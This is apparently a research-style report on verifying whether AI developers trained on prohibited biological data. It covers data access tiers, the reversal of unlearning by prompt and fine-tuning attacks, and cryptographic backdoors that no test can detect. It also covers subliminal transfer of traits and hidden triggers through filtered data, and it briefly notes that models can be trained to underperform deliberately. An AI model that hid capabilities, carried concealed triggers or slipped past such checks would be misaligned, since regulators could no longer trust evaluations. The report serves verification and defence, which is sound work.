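| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | None required |
| BDL-1 | General data on viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access, with logs |
| BDL-2 | Data on key traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals | Accredited identity |
| BDL-3 | Data on key traits of viruses likely to infect humans | Approval of each use |
| BDL-4 | Data on more dangerous variants of viruses that could cause human pandemics | Screening in advance |

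At the top two levels, scientists would work inside a trusted research environment, a secure computer system where they run their code on data that cannot leave. They could take out only results that had been checked. If they trained a model on highly hazardous data there, they could not take out the raw weights. Health researchers already use such systems for patient records, though not for large AI training runs.

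These controls could make an exclusion claim easier to check. If the only copies of a dataset are in a few secure systems, the access logs show who could have trained on it. A developer that never appears in the logs would have had to steal the data, obtain it from someone with access, or produce similar data itself. Logs are weaker evidence at BDL-1 and BDL-2, where users could export copies. The proposal also includes watermarks for tracing leaks, similar to the seeded datasets discussed earlier, but Bloomfield and colleagues say the watermarks are hard to keep intact through editing and laboratory work.

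The proposal by Bloomfield and colleagues covers only newly created data. The viral sequences that Evo 2's developers excluded are already public, so enforcing a rule against training on them would still require auditing each developer. For new data, an independent Pathogen Data Board would write the classification rules. The lead scientist on a project would classify its data before collecting any, and a committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline. The rules would apply to private companies as well as to scientists with government grants.

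More than 100 researchers have endorsed controls on hazardous biological data, following a meeting for the 50th anniversary of the Asilomar conference. Scientists at the original conference agreed on early safety rules for genetic engineering. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, argues for the controls. Supporters' institutions include Johns Hopkins, Oxford, Fordham and Stanford (Euronews, 2026), as well as Columbia and New York University (Axios, *AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). Axios also reports that Jassi Pannu, who co-wrote the proposal, complained that developers have to guess which data is risky because there is no expert-backed guidance.

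The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), a non-profit that also works on biosecurity, supports restricting access to data. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) proposes similar tiers for the AI tools themselves and checks on who uses them.

### Objections from open science

Scientists rely on open data to check and build on one another's results, and restrictions could slow research that protects people. Deep mutational scans and similar experiments, which measure the effects of many mutations at once, can help both vaccine designers and people with bad intentions. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026) argues that access matters most during an outbreak, when the case for restriction can also look strongest, and asks for fast exceptions. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the controls for any pathogen causing a significant ongoing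 outbreak, but this exception would not cover the first days, before anyone knows how significant the outbreak is.

Access committees can also be slow and arbitrary. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that the US National Institutes of Health committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to decide, and that their decisions are hard to appeal. They propose guaranteed deadlines and independent appeals to avoid this. Secure systems with enough computing power to train AI models would be expensive, so they want the US Congress to fund one that small laboratories could use.

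The US National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) explains that data can meet the open-science principles known as FAIR (findable, accessible, interoperable and reusable) and still have access controls. But knowing that the data exists is of little use to a researcher who is refused access.

A more basic uncertainty is whether the levels cover the right data. They are based on the assumption that a model needs laboratory measurements of what viruses do to acquire the most dangerous abilities. Bloomfield and colleagues note that some models already predict how well a virus will function from sequences alone, and say they would have to revise the levels if models can generalise well enough from such data. Jaime Yassif, writing for NTI, also considers it unresolved whether controls should cover only data on human pathogens or a broader range of biological data.

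National rules would also have limited reach, because a laboratory in a country without controls could openly publish the same kind of data. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that the system can work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts similar rules. Until then, a verifier would have to check for similar data published abroad as well as restricted data obtained at home.

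## Why testing a trained model cannot show that knowledge is absent

A verifier who cannot see the training records could test the finished model for hazardous knowledge instead. If the model cannot answer questions about a dangerous virus, the verifier might conclude that it lacks the knowledge, or even that the developer kept the data out. Neither conclusion follows. The argument against the first has four steps:

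1. A test reveals only what its questions and methods draw out of the model.
2. A better method may draw out more.
3. No finite set of tests covers every method.
4. A search that finds nothing therefore limits only what that kind of search can find.

### Gains from better methods

A wrong answer doesn't prove that a model lacks the knowledge, because the tester may just have asked badly. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, on a benchmark of software vulnerabilities. The model first exploited 5% of the buffer overflows, a common kind of memory error. When other researchers gave the same model better scaffolding, meaning the tools and instructions around it, it exploited 71% in a single attempt and 100% with several.

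*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a similar gap for Claude Sonnet 3.5, which solved 33% of a set of programming tasks with little help of this kind and 62.2% with more. In both cases the first score depended heavily on how much work the testers had done, although it looked like a measure of the model.

If a model correctly answers 60% of a random sample of questions, it will probably answer about 60% of the rest of the set correctly when asked in the same way. This prediction doesn't extend to other wordings or tools, and there are far too many of these to try. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10¹⁰⁰ prompts of just 20 tokens. Che, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities*, point out that this is more than the number of particles in the known universe. Developers can also train a model to withhold what it knows,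 so a low score may be deliberate.

### Unlearning and its reversal

Unlearning alters a trained model so that it no longer shows certain knowledge. A developer might use it after finding prohibited material in the training data of a model that would be expensive to retrain. Unlearned models are also useful for checking whether a test that finds nothing is right, because researchers know the models once had the knowledge.

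Some unlearning methods raise the model's loss on the unwanted texts, the reverse of ordinary training. Another, called RMU, disrupts the model's internal signals when the topic comes up. Both can bring scores on the topic close to the level of guessing. But *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?* (Doshi and Stickland, 2024) found that rephrasing the questions, or putting five worked examples in the prompt, could raise accuracy more than tenfold. Further training on unrelated data restored nearly all of the original performance.

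Fine-tuning on the forgotten topic is a stronger attack, but it might teach the model the material again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, avoided this by using facts that can't be worked out from one another, such as the years of unrelated events. They applied unlearning to all the facts, fine-tuned the model on 628 of them, and tested it on 157 others. If accuracy on the 157 rises, the model must have retained them, because the 628 contain no clue to the answers.

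They also defined what full removal would mean. Let Y be the answer to a question that nobody could guess, θ the trained weights and U the unlearning procedure. The procedure has removed the information if

I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, a measure of how much knowing one quantity helps to predict the other. For example, the World Health Organization was founded in 1948. If it had been founded in 1949 instead, the weights after successful unlearning would not differ in any predictable way.

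None of the unlearning methods brought accuracy close to chance. Deeb and Roger compared the unlearned models with the original after the same fine-tuning. For knowledge from pre-training, the unlearned models reached at least 88% of the original's accuracy when unlearning had left their other abilities nearly intact. Guessing would reach a much smaller share. For example, if the original scored 70% on questions with four options, guessing would reach 36% of that. This test can show that information remains, but even a score near chance would have shown only that it was probably gone.

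In a broader comparison, Che and colleagues used eight methods to remove biological knowledge from an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model, then tried to recover it with five attacks that change the prompt and six that change the model's weights or internal signals. The table gives scores on WMDP-Bio, the question set on which *Deep Ignorance* based its tests, where guessing scores 25%.

| Unlearning method | Score before attack | After best prompt attack | After best attack on the model itself |
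|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 70% | 75% | 71% |
| RMU | 26% | 34% | 57% |
| ELM | 24% | 38% | 71% |
| RR | 26% | 28% | 66% |
| PB&J | 31% | 32% | 64% |
| TAR | 28% | 29% | 36% |

The other three methods ended between 64% and 67%. Che and colleagues report that 16 steps of fine-tuning could undo the leading methods. A tester who could only prompt the model would have thought that RR had worked almost perfectly. Only TAR stayed below 46%, the score a model can get by always choosing the longest answer, but TAR had damaged the model so badly that the model struggled to write fluently.

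In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2025), one unlearning method lowered a model's accuracy on a set of scientific abstracts and computer code from 78.9% to between 66% and 71%. One pass of fine-tuning on the same texts raised it back to about 77%. Repeated unlearning ruined some other models' performance on everything. Adversarial prompts and worked examples recovered nothing from these models, but fine-tuning restored their performance. Xu and colleagues found one case of targeted forgetting that they could not reverse, though they call it only "seemingly irreversible".

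Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, showed that two models can give nearly the same answers but retain different amounts of knowledge. They trained a small model on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and a second model on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's output probabilities until the two nearly matched on both languages. When they fine-tuned both on Korean, the bilingual model learned it much faster. Comparing the models' answers before this fine-tuning would have suggested that neither knew Korean.

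The same experiments suggest that removal is possible. When Lee and colleagues trained a fresh network to copy an unlearned model's outputs, the new network relearned the unwanted material far more slowly, in some cases about as slowly as a model trained on filtered data. A version that needs less computing starts from a partly randomised copy of the unlearned model. At its strongest setting, it resisted relearning as well as the filtered model did, with 60–80% of the computing needed to retrain from scratch.

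Results from 2026 are mostly discouraging. *Measure, Don't Optimize* (2026) examined the internal signals of 398 public models produced by eight unlearning methods. In most of them, the concepts they were meant to forget remained more accessible than in a reference model trained without the material. Training a model to do well on this audit improved its score, but later attacks recovered more knowledge, so a verifier should not let developers train against its tests. *Leak-Resistant Unlearning* (2026) found that questions requiring several steps of reasoning often recovered more than direct ones.

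Suppressed knowledge may return so easily because unlearning changes the weights very little. *Understanding Empirical Unlearning with Combinatorial Interpretability* (2026) found that erasing a rule from small networks trained on logical rules often left the weights near their earlier values. Training on unrelated rules then tended to move the weights back in the direction they had come from.

### Undetectable backdoors

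In theory, a model can have hidden behaviour that no practical test can detect. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a backdoor in the model. With a secret key, it can then make tiny changes to any application so that the model approves it.

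Their first construction works for any classifier and uses a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce but anyone can check. The model behaves normally unless the input contains a valid signature. A tester without the key would have to forge a signature to find an input that changes the model's behavior, which cryptographers believe is infeasible. The guarantee covers only testers who query the model, so someone who reads the weights might notice the signature check.

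The second construction works even against a tester who has the weights and the training data. It applies to simple models in which one layer consists of random numbers that training never changes. The company trains honestly on the agreed data but chooses the "random" numbers according to a secret pattern. To tell them apart from truly random numbers, the tester would have to solve a mathematical problem that cryptographers also consider infeasible.

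If these assumptions hold, no general test can certify that a model has no hidden behaviour. By analogy, a developer could in principle build a model that answers prohibited questions only for someone with the key, and others could question it for years without finding out. Fine-tuning might not remove such behaviour, because Goldwasser and colleagues show that backdoors of the first type can survive further training.

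The result does not suggest that ordinary models contain such backdoors, since someone has to plant them. The stronger proof does not cover large language models, in which training changes essentially all the weights. It also concerns a switch in a classifier's behaviour, not whether a language model could store a large body of knowledge without leaving detectable traces.

It also doesn't rule out checking how the developer trained the model. Goldwasser and colleagues suggest that the verifier could supply the random numbers and require proof that the developer used them. The seed that Choi and colleagues derive from the dataset would serve much the same purpose.

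A proof in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) limits the result further. It covers backdoors that an attacker plants only through labelled examples in the training data. Training that installs a hidden rule from examples is itself a way of learning the rule, so a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can run the same procedure and recover the rule. If the rule is too hard to learn, the attacker cannot install it this way. In experiments on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, Kaneko found no backdoor that both worked and resisted recovery.

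This helps a defender who has already caught some of the triggering inputs. A verifier who doesn't know whether a backdoor exists will usually have no such inputs, and Kaneko's proof doesn't address how to detect a backdoor. It also doesn't cover backdoors that a developer writes directly into the weights.

### Missing knowledge and unused data

Even a perfect test of a model's knowledge would not show whether the developer used prohibited data, because a model can lack the knowledge even if the developer used such data, and can have it even if the developer did not.

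*We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun et al., 2026) illustrates the difference with a dataset of shapes that contains many circles and few stars. If the developer deletes two circles and a star and retrains, the new model still recognises the deleted circles, because it learned about circles from the others, but it no longer recognises the star. Similarly, a model that never trained on a particular virology paper may answer questions about it correctly if other papers cover the same material.

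They call removing the influence of particular examples "untraining" and removing a whole concept "unlearning". Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, draw almost the same distinction but use "unlearning" only for deleting specified data. A verifier who reads that a developer has "unlearned" something should ask which of the two the developer means.

A model may also learn a fact that no document in its training data states. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) gave five large cities code names, such as "City 50337" for Paris, and fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on about 5,000 examples per city. The examples gave only the city's distance and direction from known cities at least 2,000 kilometres away. The model could then often correctly answer questions about which country City 50337 was in and what people eat there. No example stated that City 50337 was Paris, so a filter for such statements would have removed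 nothing.

The researchers found this ability unreliable, especially in smaller models and for complex patterns. Their training data also contained many clues to one simple fact, whereas clues to a hazardous laboratory method would be scattered and incomplete. They left open whether the effect matters in practice. But GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on every task they compared, and today's models are much more capable than either, so the risk has probably grown.

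Conversely, a model may gain no usable knowledge from prohibited data. If a developer included a few hundred forbidden papers, each only once, the model could show no hazardous knowledge on any test. Whether that matters depends on the rule. A government worried about weapons cares mainly about what the model can do, while a data protection authority that orders a company to delete someone's records cares about the records themselves, whether or not the model can recite them.

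*On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (2021) argues that testing a model cannot show, even in principle, whether it was trained on particular data, because different datasets can produce the same weights. It concludes that a developer can offer for audit only a claim about the procedure it used. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) therefore proposes that developers prove they ran a deletion procedure correctly. For data that a developer says it never used, exclusion queries on a recorded training run address the question more directly.

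### Bounded claims

Testing can still support the weaker claim that people with certain skills, access and resources tried to extract the knowledge and failed. This is often enough when the concern is misuse by humans, because people can misuse only the knowledge they can extract. Barnett and Thiergart accept such claims in principle if the testers are better at extraction than any likely attacker. They think testers could outperform amateurs but might not match a state. Testers also lose their advantage if someone steals or publishes the weights.

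Access to the weights makes the claim much stronger. Che and colleagues found that fine-tuning attacks usually succeeded more than prompt attacks, and that their success predicted how well prompt attacks would do. A verifier who fine-tunes the model can therefore get a conservative estimate of what unfamiliar prompts might extract. They also found that three factors explained 89% of the variation in success across their 11 attacks, so a small set of varied attacks may represent many others.

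Their results give a rough idea of how much a failed search should reassure a verifier. The attacks raised seven of the eight unlearned models above the 46% that the longest answers score. Suppose the verifier thinks there is an even chance that a model contains hidden knowledge, and the same attacks find nothing. If the attacks never raise the score of a model that lacks the knowledge, the chance falls to

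(0.5 × 1/8) / (0.5 × 1/8 + 0.5) ≈ 11%

Eight models are too few to estimate the detection rate precisely, and the rate would be lower for a developer that had prepared for these attacks.

The verifier also needs a comparison model. Any model will learn a topic with enough fine-tuning, so the number of steps it takes means little alone. Deeb and Roger raise this objection to earlier tests, and Lee and colleagues' English-only model is an example of a comparison that answers it. If the suspect model learns the topic no faster than a model known to have trained on filtered data, it probably had no head start.

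A reference model can also reveal differences that ordinary scores miss. *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration* (2026) compared unlearned models with one retrained without the forgotten data. Some unlearning methods left a model's outputs about ten times further from the retrained model's than others did, even when the models seemed to have forgotten equally well. A verifier could rarely afford to retrain a large commercial model on filtered data and would usually have to use a smaller or older reference model.

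Finally, the claim should state the effort behind it. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's abilities that omits how the testers drew them out describes only a testing configuration. A bounded claim might read as follows, with invented figures:

> Six testers with full access to the weights spent eight weeks and 20,000 GPU-hours trying to extract the prohibited knowledge. They wrote 1,000 four-option questions on independent facts, fine-tuned the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest, repeating this with different splits until they had tested every question. They also tried the strongest published prompt attacks. The best score was 27%, compared with 25% for guessing, so these methods probably cannot score above 30%. A model of the same size, trained on filtered data, scored 26% and needed as many fine-tuning steps to learn the topic. The same methods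 extracted similar knowledge from 18 of 20 models in which the testers had hidden it. An attacker with comparable skill, access and resources would therefore probably gain little more from this model than from the filtered one. This conclusion applies to the version tested and to methods public on 1 October 2026. It does not cover better-funded attackers or information supplied in the prompt, and it does not show whether the developer used prohibited data.

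A regulator could reasonably rely on such a claim when deciding whether a company may offer a model to the public on its own servers, but would have to repeat the tests when the model changed or better methods appeared. For a model with public weights, the claim would need to rest on a much larger testing budget, because attackers could work on the same weights for years. The claim would be least useful to rival states, since each would have to assume that the other could spend more than the inspectors and had designed its model to pass their tests.

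## Synthetic data and distillation as routes for prohibited data

A developer can keep prohibited data out of a model's training set and still train the model on the information it contains. Suppose a company trains one model, called the teacher, on restricted virology papers, has it write a million textbook articles, and trains a new model, called the student, on those articles. The company can truthfully report that the student was not trained on any restricted papers, and a complete transcript of the student's training run would support that claim.

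A company might deliberately evade a ban by training a teacher model on prohibited data, then training another model on the teacher's outputs. The synthetic data field in the EU template covers a developer's unreleased models, but a company willing to break a ban could leave the teacher off the form.

Careless reuse is probably more common. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a report that the American company Thinking Machines used other developers' models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, to generate early training data for its model Inkling. Thinking Machines could name Kimi as a source, but it would know what data Kimi was trained on only if Kimi's developer, Moonshot, told it.

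A developer may also train on a model's outputs unknowingly, because people publish chatbot answers on the web and crawlers collect them. Commissioned data may contain them too. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) mentions crowd workers who used ChatGPT for tasks that clients had paid people to do. A test on the student model cannot distinguish accidental use from deliberate evasion, because both could leave the same trace.

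### What passes from teacher to student

A student model can memorise a passage only if the teacher's outputs contain it, and a teacher seldom recites its training data in answer to ordinary questions, so membership tests on the student will usually find no trace of that data. Facts and skills can still pass to the student because they don't depend on exact wording. For example, a teacher that explains a laboratory technique in a hundred different ways gives the student good material for learning it.

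Information theory limits what can pass. Let D be the prohibited data, O the teacher's outputs and S the student's weights. If the student receives nothing about D except through O, the data-processing inequality says that

I(D; S) ≤ I(D; O)

where I is mutual information, the measure that Deeb and Roger used to define complete unlearning. Training can lose information that the outputs carry about D, but it cannot add any. If the outputs would have been the same whatever D contained, the student learned nothing from D.

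This does little to reassure a verifier because the outputs can carry so much information. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, each token can carry up to about 17 bits, so a million articles of 1,000 tokens could carry up to about 17 billion bits. At roughly ten bits per word, a 1,000-word laboratory protocol needs only about 10,000 bits. Nobody can calculate I(D; O) exactly for a large model, and the measure counts all bits alike, whether they concern spelling or a dangerous method. The condition also fails if the company starts the student from the teacher's weights, or if the student's other data includes summaries of the same papers, because information then reaches the student without passing through the outputs.

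### Subliminal learning

A verifier might hope to find any prohibited content by reading the outputs. Cloud, Le and colleagues showed in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a student can pick up a trait from data in which no reader would find it. van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, describe the design:

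1. Give a teacher a trait, such as a love of owls or a tendency to misbehave, through instructions or fine-tuning.
2. Have it generate unrelated material, such as number sequences, computer code or step-by-step reasoning.
3. Delete any output that refers to the trait.
4. Fine-tune a student on the rest, and fine-tune a control student on the outputs of a model without the trait.
5. Ask both students neutral questions, such as which animal they like best.

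The student tended to take on the teacher's trait. Van der Weijden and colleagues confirmed this for animal preferences with Qwen2.5-7B, a model with public weights, and then tested preferences for politicians. A student trained on numbers from a teacher that favoured Donald Trump named him in about 78% of its answers, compared with 0.06% for the control. The researchers also trained a simple classifier to distinguish a trait teacher's numbers from control numbers, but its AUC was 0.53, barely better than chance.

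Subliminal learning is consistent with the data-processing inequality. The student trained on 10,000 sequences of up to ten numbers between 0 and 999, which can carry up to a million bits, while identifying one of ten animals takes fewer than four. The student learned the preference from the numbers even though the classifier could not detect it there.

Cloud and colleagues explained this by the weights that teacher and student share at the start. Here is a simplified version of the argument, for a student trained to minimise squared error. Suppose the student has the starting weights and the teacher has moved a small step Δ away from them. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about JΔ, where J is a matrix recording how much each weight affects each output. A training step towards the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights by ηJᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and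 the teacher's own step is

Δ · ηJᵀJΔ = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

The student therefore moves in the teacher's direction or not at all, even if the input is unrelated to what the teacher learned. If the student starts from different weights, its J is different and the guarantee no longer holds. Consistent with this, Cloud and colleagues found that a preference for owls did not pass from GPT-4.1 to a Qwen model.

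Later studies found the effect fragile. Van der Weijden and colleagues found that it was weaker in Google's Gemma than in Qwen and almost absent in Ministral, and that some animals became less popular after training on numbers from the teacher that favored them. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that the effect depended on the size of the LoRA add-on used for fine-tuning and vanished when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the standing instructions given to the model. One student named wolves in 50% of its answers under the instructions used in training but in only 13% without them, compared with 9% before training.

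Researchers now disagree about whether the teacher and student must share a base model. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) tested three animals and found no transfer between OLMo and Qwen in either direction. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, found transfer between unrelated models, and also when they trained all the weights of a small model, but the effect was usually much weaker. The table shows how often a student trained on a biased teacher's numbers favoured the animal more than every control student did, and how much its probability of naming the animal typically rose in those runs. The Pythia models had 160 million weights unless otherwise noted.

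| Teacher and student | Runs above every control | Median rise in those runs, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Pythia models with 160 and 410 million weights | 18% | 1.9 |
| Pythia and OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

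The strongest transfer between different Pythia models often came after long training that also damaged the student's language ability, so ordinary distillation may pass on less. Transfer was more consistent when the student learned from the teacher's next-token probabilities instead of its text. In these experiments, a preference for bears passed from teacher to student in 26 of 30 pairs of different models.

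A teacher model can pass skills and backdoors to a student, as well as preferences, through data unrelated to them. Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Owls*, trained a teacher to count letters in lists of words, then trained a student from the same base model on 11,000 of the teacher's answers to unrelated questions. The student's accuracy at counting rose from 27% to 60%, compared with 95% for the teacher. They also trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name. A student trained on number sequences from that teacher answered in French to 23.5% of prompts with women's names and to none with men's names.

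A harder skill, predicting the outputs of a small random neural network, transferred only when the student trained on the teacher's 32 highest probabilities for each token. The student's predictions then explained 38% of the variation in the network's outputs, compared with 92% for the teacher's. When the student trained only on the teacher's sampled words, it learned the format of the answers but nothing about their values. A company that owns both models has access to all of the teacher's probabilities, which carry far more information than the sampled words.

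Dubiński and colleagues did not test whether a body of facts, such as the contents of a set of papers, can pass from teacher to student this way. A company evading a ban could transfer such facts much more efficiently through articles about the prohibited subject, and a content filter could catch those. But the company could easily start its teacher and student from the same base model, and filtering the outputs is least reliable when they share one.

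*Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) tests a method for finding the hidden signal in a suspect dataset. The method converts the dataset's answers into points representing their meaning, subtracts the points for clean answers, and compares the difference with a long list of topics. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, it scored 0.83 at identifying the topic when the researchers knew the teacher model and 0.46 when they did not.

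### Traces of watermarked outputs

A verifier can get stronger evidence if the teacher's outputs carry a watermark. Just as marks in human-written data reveal training on a particular collection, the watermark reveals training on the teacher's outputs. Sander and colleagues had Llama 2 write 100,000 instructions and answers, about 14 million tokens, with a green-list watermark. They then fine-tuned Llama 1 on datasets containing between 0% and 100% watermarked text, and counted how often it chose green words where the watermark would have favoured them.

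| Tester's access to the student | Tester has the outputs used in training | Tester does not have them |
|---|---|---|
| Word probabilities | p < 10⁻³⁰ with 1% marked data | p < 10⁻⁵ with 5% marked data |
| Answers only | p < 10⁻¹⁰ with 1% marked data | p < 10⁻⁵ with 10% marked data |

The test that used only the student's answers took roughly 10,000 queries. It also had to account for phrases repeated from the prompts, because the prompts carried the watermark and a student's answers can repeat them. When the researchers scored those phrases, models that had never trained on watermarked text got average p-values below 10⁻³⁰, which would have falsely implicated their developers. After the researchers stopped scoring words that followed a word sequence already in the prompt, the average was 0.42, close to the expected 0.5.

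The trace weakens if the student's developer fine-tunes it again on human-written text. With 10% marked data, this raised the p-value from about 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻⁸. Testing in the wrong language can also hide the trace. The watermark's design matters even more. The secret key chooses the green words based on the tokens just before them, and increasing the number of preceding tokens from one to four raised the p-value in one test from about 10⁻⁴⁴ to 0.04. A longer context makes each pattern rarer in the training data, so the student learns it less well. All these results concern fine-tuning, where the marked share can be large.

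Watermarked text is becoming common for a different reason. The EU has required providers to mark AI-generated content since August 2026, and Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) announced a watermark for text from new Claude models. Developers could use such marks to find machine-written pages in their web crawls, though each company has its own key. Anthropic offers detection as a private preview to eligible organisations, including regulators.

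It is uncertain whether this mark would survive in a student. Anthropic says that its key uses "a few words" before each choice, so the trace may be faint. The watermark is also sparse in code and factual passages, where few word choices are correct, and a company distilling technical knowledge would collect mostly those. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (2026) describes a mark designed specifically to show up in students. None of these marks helps against a company that trains its own secret teacher, because that company has no reason to add one.

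### TrainProVe and image generators

A student may do a completely different job from its teacher, for example when a developer trains an image classifier on pictures from an image generator. The classifier produces only labels, so there are no pictures to examine for a watermark. Xie, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Training Data Provenance Verification*, developed TrainProVe for this case. The generator's owner carries out these steps:

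1. Generate two sets of pictures of the classifier's categories, using differently worded prompts for each set.
2. Train a comparison classifier on one set.
3. Run the comparison classifier and the suspect on the other set and record their accuracy, batch by batch.
4. Use a statistical test to check whether the suspect's average accuracy is unusually low compared with the other classifier's batches. If it is not, conclude that the suspect trained on the generator's pictures.

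The method is based on the idea that a classifier does best on pictures like those it trained on. Xie and colleagues tested the method with four image generators and three sets of categories, varying the suspect models' designs and training settings, and report that it was right more than 99% of the time.

This result is less reassuring than it looks because the test presumes that the suspect used the pictures. Its significance level limits how often it clears a developer who did use them, not how often it accuses one who did not. A very good classifier trained on real photographs might do as well as the comparison classifier and be wrongly flagged. Smaller samples make false accusations more likely because they give the test less power to clear anyone. The supporting theorem compares the largest possible gaps in accuracy between classifiers, so it does not prove that two classifiers with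 a small gap share a source. A court would want results for strong classifiers trained on many kinds of real pictures before relying on the method.

### Tests of model descent

Other tests check whether one model descends from another, by direct modification or by distillation. According to *Fingerprinting Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), existing tests for distillation often require a watermark in the teacher beforehand. The method in *Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (2025) needs only the student's weights, and one version picks the most likely teacher from a list of candidates. Such a test will pick a teacher even if the real one is missing from the list, as it would be if it were a secret intermediate model.

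Training order can provide evidence with an error rate that the owner can calculate. Liu and Sharma cite research showing that language models retain the rough order of their training data. An owner that randomly shuffled its data before training could measure a suspect model's loss on many of the texts and check whether it is lower for texts that came later. The owner would then shuffle the list of positions 999 times and repeat the calculation each time. If the suspect has no connection with the owner's model, the real order has a 1 in 1,000 chance of giving the strongest result.

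This method suits a suspect model fine-tuned from a copy of the owner's weights. It would probably fail for a student trained only on outputs, because ordinary answers contain little sign of the order of the training texts. The owner also has to keep a record of that order, and a verifier investigating a secret teacher would not have one.

### The distillation disputes

The best-known accusations are that Chinese developers distilled American models. In 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of distilling its models, according to Semafor's *Anthropic accuses Chinese firms of distillation attacks* (2026). OpenAI repeated the accusation in a letter to a US House of Representatives committee dated 12 February 2026. According to Computer Weekly's *US artificial intelligence developers accuse Chinese firms of stealing their data*, OpenAI wrote that Chinese companies were using third-party routing services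 and unauthorised resellers to get around its restrictions.

Eleven days later, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. In September, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*. By then Anthropic had attributed campaigns against Claude to seven Chinese labs.

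Anthropic's figures come from its own records of who used Claude. They are good evidence that someone collected a lot of text. At 1,000 tokens each, 16 million exchanges would be 16 billion tokens, over a thousand times the fine-tuning data in Sander and colleagues' experiment. But the figures do not show which models trained on the text or how much they gained from it, and outsiders cannot check how Anthropic linked the accounts to the three companies. EconoTimes also notes that the disclosures do not measure how much Chinese AI depends on distillation.

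Usage records miss some routes. Tom's Hardware reports that foreign companies have bought logs of other people's conversations with American models. The logs come from legitimate accounts, so the American company sees ordinary customers and never learns who trained on the answers.

Evidence from the suspected student model would fill this gap. Claude's text did not yet carry the new watermark when Anthropic made its February accusation, but an accuser with logs could send each logged prompt to the same version of its own model again and collect, say, 99 new answers. If the suspect never trained on the logged answer, that answer is one of 100 random draws and has a 1% chance of getting the lowest loss from the suspect. Pooled over thousands of prompts, even a slight tendency toward lower loss on the logged answers would be strong evidence that the suspect trained on them. The test requires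 the suspect's word probabilities, which are available for the many Chinese models with public weights. It would fail if the suspect's developer had rewritten the answers or bought different ones.

Tom's Hardware reports that China has rejected the accusations and threatened "countermeasures" if the US uses the accusations to hold back Chinese developers. Critics point out that the American companies are themselves accused of training on other people's work without permission. The charge of hypocrisy may be fair, but it doesn't affect whether the distillation took place.

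### Remedies and their limits

The simplest remedy is to require developers to declare every parent model, meaning any model whose outputs they trained on. The EU template already requires this for synthetic data. But in one kind of distillation that Tang and colleagues tested, the student wrote all the text and the teacher only supplied probabilities for each next token. A developer could argue that such a teacher generated no data. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) showed that a mark can pass to a student even through a model's scores for the student's answers, so the declaration should also cover models that grade or rank answers.

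Naming a parent model helps only if the verifier can find out what that model was trained on. The parent may be a closed model with only a vague summary of its training data, and it may have parents of its own. If each developer in a chain of five has a 90% chance of reporting its model's parents correctly, the full record of ancestry will be correct only 59% of the time. For unlabelled machine-written text from the web, nobody can list the models that wrote it.

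Lineage records would make these declarations checkable by linking the proofs for single training runs:

1. Each developer commits to a record of its model's training by publishing a hash.
2. When a model generates training data, the developer signs a statement with the hashes of the data, the prompts and the model's weights.
3. The student's training record includes this statement.
4. The verifier follows the statements back from one model to the next, and regenerates a few random outputs from the recorded settings to check that the named model produced them.

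The verifier could then calculate what share of the student's data it can trace to sources it has checked. It could not trace data past any model without a record, and nearly all models lack one today. Companies that sell access to closed models would have to sign their outputs for customers who may be competitors, and few have an incentive to do so. A company could also omit the statement and label the secret teacher's articles as human writing.

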